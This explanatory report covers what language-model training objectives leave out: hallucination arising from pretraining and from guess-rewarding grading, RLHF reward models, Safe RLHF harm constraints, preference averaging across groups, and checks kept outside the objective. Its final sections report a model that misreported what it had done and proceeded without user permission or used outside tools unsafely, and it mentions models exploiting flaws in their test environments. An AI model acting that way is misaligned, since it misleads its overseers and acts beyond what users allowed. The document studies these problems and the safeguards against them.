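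*GESD* (2026) and *MESD* (2026) avoid fixed weights by searching for the Pareto frontier of predictive performance, fairness of decisions and similarity of explanations between groups. MESD also covers subgroups defined by combinations of attributes, such as race and sex. Both use a genetic algorithm. It tries many candidate solutions, favours those that no other candidate beats on every measure, and combines and varies them to produce new ones. In MESD each candidate is a set of training settings, and the search scores the resulting models on a test set, so the bank would need fresh data to check the model it chose.

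In all these studies, the researchers either decided how to balance the requirements or left the decision to whoever picks a model from the frontier. A search on validation data produced the weights of 0.5 and 0.2, but the researchers had to choose which scores it balanced. Ross and Doshi-Velez stated their compromise more openly, choosing the penalty weight that gave the highest accuracy on attacked validation images as long as the network kept at least 97% of its accuracy on ordinary ones.

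## What do the training objectives of large language models leave out?

Developers pretrain a large language model by minimising its average logarithmic loss on the next token. Most then train it on example answers with the same loss, and finally use reinforcement learning to maximise an average reward for whole responses. None of these objectives contains a separate term for truth or harm, so a model learns to avoid false or harmful responses only as far as the data and the reward discourage them.

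### Why good prediction produces false statements

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining leads models to make false statements even if the training text contains none. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods *hallucinations*.

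Suppose a text is about to state the birthday of someone absent from the model's training data. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, its loss on the true date is ln 365, or about 5.9. If it assigns 99% probability to "I don't know" and spreads the other 1% evenly over the dates, its loss is about 10.5. The logarithmic loss therefore favours naming a date, although a date drawn from the even distribution is wrong 364 times in 365.

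To make the argument general, Kalai and colleagues relate generating statements to classifying them. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones, with |V| and |E| members. A classifier must sort a mixture in which half the statements come from the training distribution and half are random members of E. It uses the language model's own probabilities, and accepts a statement if its probability is above 1/|E|. Then

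share of false output ≥ 2 × classification error rate − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ is the difference between the probability that the model gives to all the statements above the cut-off and their true probability in the training distribution.

Both kinds of classification error lead to false output. When the classifier accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E| and will sometimes generate it. When the classifier rejects valid training statements, a substantial share of the training distribution lies below the cut-off. If δ is small, about the same share of the model's output also lies below it. Each valid statement there has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid statements can make up at most |V|/|E| of that output, and the rest is false.

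Pretraining tends to keep δ small for the same reason that empirical risk minimisation tends to produce calibrated lending scores. If the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off is too high, lowering that total reduces the average loss.

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the amount of false output depends on the *singleton rate*, the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. Alan Turing showed that this share estimates how much of the distribution a sample has missed. If a fifth of the examples concern people mentioned once, about a fifth of new examples will concern people the data never mentioned. With N training examples and 364 wrong dates per person, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability,

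share of false output ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

For a calibrated model with a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million examples, the lower limit is about 18%. Some calibrated model provably achieves about 20%, so the limit is nearly exact. With only 10,000 examples, the correction exceeds 20%, which makes the lower limit negative and therefore uninformative. The theorem assumes that every fact is independent of the others and has one fixed wording.

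Other errors come from models that are too simple. Older language models predicted each word from the two before it, so they could not determine whether "completely out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind", and got at least half of such cases wrong. DeepSeek-V3 gave 2 or 3 as the number of Ds in DEEPSEEK in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, counts letters reliably. A better model removes errors like these, but it can't supply a birthday that is not in its data.

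Kalai and colleagues' conclusion that hallucination is inevitable applies to models that fit the distribution of text well, not to every system. As a counterexample, they describe a program that answers some questions using a database and a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never states a falsehood, but it would predict ordinary text very badly.

Whether a statement counts as a hallucination depends on how a theory defines falsehood. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, an earlier theory by Kalai and Vempala defined a fact as anything the training distribution could produce. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it made a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 theory by Kalai and colleagues separates valid statements from errors directly, but assumes the training text contains no errors. Real text contains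 many, and they expect these errors to raise the rate of false output.

### The reward is another average

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, describe how developers turn these choices into a *reward model* R, which gives every response a number. The probability that people prefer response A to response B is modelled as

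1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))),

and training minimises the logarithmic loss on the recorded choices. If 75% of people prefer A, the loss is lowest when A's reward is ln 3, or about 1.1, above B's. Fitting the reward model is thus another case of empirical risk minimisation.

The language model then learns to maximise

E[R(x, y)] − β × D(model, reference model),

where x is a prompt and y is the model's own response. The reference model is usually the language model as it was before this stage. D is the kind of divergence that TRADES uses to compare predictions before and after an attack, and β is a fixed penalty weight.

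The best solution multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by exp(R/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the reference model gives response A 90% of the time and response B 10%, and that the rewards are 0 for A and 1 for B. The trained model gives B 23% of the time at β = 1, 45% at β = 0.5 and 94% at β = 0.2. The penalty keeps the model close to responses like those that people have compared, where the reward model is more reliable. But it works the same way whether or not a reward is deserved, so B would become just as common if it were a flattering falsehood that the reward model overrated.

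The reward is a proxy for the quality of a response, as health costs are for medical need. People's choices are used to measure quality, and the reward model approximates those choices. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, the reward models matched the annotators' choices in 74% to 78% of test comparisons.

Like an average loss, an average reward can hide rare failures. If dangerous advice scores 10 points below the usual response but occurs once in 1,000 prompts, it lowers the average by 0.01 points. A slightly friendlier tone in the other responses could outweigh that loss.

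### Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Reinforcement learning can also weaken the calibration that pretraining provides. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning.

Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the remaining hallucination to how developers grade models. Most tests award 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Developers can use the same grade as the training reward for questions that a computer can mark, such as mathematics problems, and training then directly encourages guessing.

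They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of an answer becomes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. A cautious model answers "I don't know" to the rest, while a guessing model tries all 40 and gets 10 right.

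| Deduction for a wrong answer | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 70 |
| 1 point (t = 0.5) | 60 | 40 |
| 9 points (t = 0.9) | 60 | −200 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but its rubric may score that answer below a fair one that contains a hallucination. They argue that new tests for hallucination won't help much while the main leaderboards keep rewarding guesses. They want developers to add confidence thresholds to existing tests.

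Ideally, the deduction for a wrong answer would match the harm it does, as when a hospital decides how many false alarms are as bad as one missed cancer. That harm differs between users and applications, so no single deduction suits everyone. But if the question states a confidence threshold, one model can do well at every threshold by answering only when its confidence is high enough.

The count of benchmarks shows that developers have an incentive to build models that guess, but not how much of the hallucination in released models this incentive causes. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that RLHF and related methods reduce hallucinations such as common misconceptions, so training after pretraining can either increase or reduce hallucination.

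### Scoring confidence as well as correctness

A threshold divides answers into those worth giving and those not worth giving. A model could instead give its best answer together with a probability that it is right, and leave the decision to the user. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) takes up this idea of training models to reason about their uncertainty. A reward of this kind can subtract the squared error of the stated confidence q:

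reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated probability q equals p, where it equals p². A model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true probability. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% gives an expected reward of 0.09, while claiming certainty gives −0.40. Under right-or-wrong grading, the expected reward would be 0.30 in both cases.

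The choice of squared error matters because, under a logarithmic penalty, a best guess with a 30% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 30% would have an expected reward of 0.30 − 0.61, or −0.31. An absurd answer with a stated confidence of 0% would get 0. The absurd answer would score higher than the best guess whenever the best guess had less than about a 65% chance of being right. A confidence term can therefore reward accurate stated confidence and still lead the model to choose worse answers.

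The reward is also higher when a model states more confidence on easy questions than on hard ones, which calibration alone does not require. A model that is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence on every question earns 0.36 on average. If the same model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 30% chance on the other half, it earns 0.45 on average by stating those figures instead.

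### A limit on expected harm

Ordinary RLHF gives each response a single score, even though people may value responses for conflicting reasons. Dai and colleagues use the example of someone who asks how to become a serial killer. A detailed answer is more helpful in the narrow sense, while a refusal is less harmful. Their annotators therefore ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled a response harmful if it posed a risk in any of 14 categories.

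The helpfulness rankings train a reward model R, and the harmlessness rankings train a *cost model* C. Rankings alone determine only differences in cost, since adding 5 to every cost leaves the order unchanged. The loss for C therefore includes an extra term, which pushes the cost above zero for responses labelled harmful and below zero for the rest. This gives zero a fixed meaning, so it can serve as a limit:

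maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0.

The number d makes the limit stricter, and training enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier.

Dai and colleagues initially wanted the cost of every response to be at most zero, but they limited the average cost instead because the stricter condition is hard to enforce. This lets harmless responses offset harmful ones. Suppose harmless responses have a cost of −1 and harmful ones have a cost of 5. If the average must be at most zero (d = 0), a model can give harmful responses to up to one prompt in six. Lowering the limit to −0.5 (d = 0.5) reduces the maximum to one in twelve.

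The team started from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, and went through three rounds of collecting preferences and training. Before the second and third rounds, it searched for prompts that still produced harmful responses and added them to the data. On the team's own test prompts, the share of responses that annotators labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human evaluations, the model's Elo score, a rating based on pairwise comparisons, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, the final model would win about 89% of comparisons with the original on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

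Some of these gains may come from the separate labels for helpfulness and safety and from the added prompts, not only from the constraint. When the researchers trained on a single overall preference for each pair of responses, helpfulness rose notably, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. Agreement among annotators was also higher when they judged helpfulness (69.0%) and safety (66.5%) separately than when they gave an overall preference (61.7%).

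The team also compared the multiplier with seven fixed penalty weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved one aim but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but GPT-4 still judged their responses worse than Safe RLHF's. The team tested no weight between 2 and 5, so one in that range might do better. The comparison nonetheless supports Ramirez and colleagues' case for constraints. They warn that a fixed penalty can let a language model give a few unsafe responses in exchange for a modest gain in helpfulness. Safe RLHF also permits some unsafe responses, but it sets an explicit limit.

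Researchers have since tried to make the limit more dependable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes two methods that learn from human preferences without fitting a reward model, and proves that they converge to the best solution. It also covers continuing conversations, whereas Dai and colleagues trained only on single exchanges.

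Some of these methods collect feedback by running slightly altered copies of the model, and a copy may be harmful even if the finished model is not. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore requires every version that runs during training to meet the harm limits, and gives an algorithm that achieves this with high probability. Such guarantees cover only the harms that the constraints measure.

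### Whose preferences does the reward average?

Annotators may disagree because they want different things, and a single reward model averages these differences. Suppose 80% of annotators belong to one group, and 75% of that group prefer response A to response B. In the smaller group, only 10% prefer A. Overall, 62% of annotators prefer A, so its reward is about 0.5 higher than B's. If the KL penalty weight β is small enough, the trained model almost always gives A.

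An engineer could instead maximise the satisfaction of the worse-off group, which is similar to minimising worst-group loss. The model would then give each response half the time. The table shows how often people get the response they prefer.

| Method | Larger group | Smaller group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give A | 75% | 10% | 62% |
| Maximise the worse-off group's satisfaction | 50% | 50% | 50% |
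| Give A to the larger group and B to the smaller | 75% | 90% | 78% |

The worst-group objective helps the smaller group but serves the larger one considerably worse. Adapting the response works better for both, much as separate classifiers can in lending. A chatbot may not need information about a user's group to do this, because it can ask what the user wants or follow an instruction about length or tone.

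Worst-group objectives are easier to defend for matters of taste than for matters of fact. If the smaller group prefers B because it repeats a popular misconception, giving B more often makes the group more satisfied but less well informed. The comparisons record which response people chose but not whether they chose it for its tone or its content, so the engineer needs other evidence to tell these cases apart.

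### Checks kept outside the objective

A developer may leave a term out on purpose, because a model trained to do well on a check can learn to pass it without having the property the check is meant to detect. OpenAI recommends such an omission in its September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI advises against showing automated graders the model's written reasoning during reinforcement learning, though monitors can still read it.

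The guidelines also recommend that developers check the training data by hand and with AI agents, and adjust graders to penalise models that exploit flaws in their test environments. Other recommendations fall outside the objective, such as isolating models from outside systems and installing live monitoring that can pause a training run. OpenAI calls these early guidelines and expects to revise them. They cover reinforcement learning but not how a model is used later.

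Developers can also set a requirement for the finished model and refuse to release one that fails. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* describes how, in September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship model GPT-6 Astra. The new model was better at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it did worse than its predecessor in two areas: it was not always honest about what it had or had not done, and it sometimes proceeded with a task without the user's permission or used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

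The model had improved on what OpenAI calls "laziness", or giving up too easily. In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Jain describes a trade-off between staying within the permitted scope and persisting on difficult tasks. A reward for finished tasks could encourage both persistence and overstepping, since a model that gives up or stops to ask for permission may finish fewer tasks. OpenAI has not said that this caused the problem. OpenAI treated its safety standard as a condition for release, so a gain in persistence could not compensate for the failures in honesty and scope. If it had combined these measures in a weighted sum, a large enough gain in persistence could have offset those failures.

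OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) applies the same approach to earlier stages. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI says that it can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm during research, so it depends heavily on isolation and trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It accepts that these requirements slow releases. They also leave the judgement with the company, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it. Jain's account of GPT-6.1 Astra gives no score or threshold that an outsider could check.

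A test outside the objective can still influence training. According to a Wall Street Journal passage quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI hopes to run more reinforcement learning on the model underlying GPT-6.1 Astra. If a developer trains one version after another and releases the first that passes, it is using the tests to select a model, much as it would use a validation set. If each unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of ten independent unsafe versions passes is about 40%. Testing the chosen version again on new cases reduces this risk.
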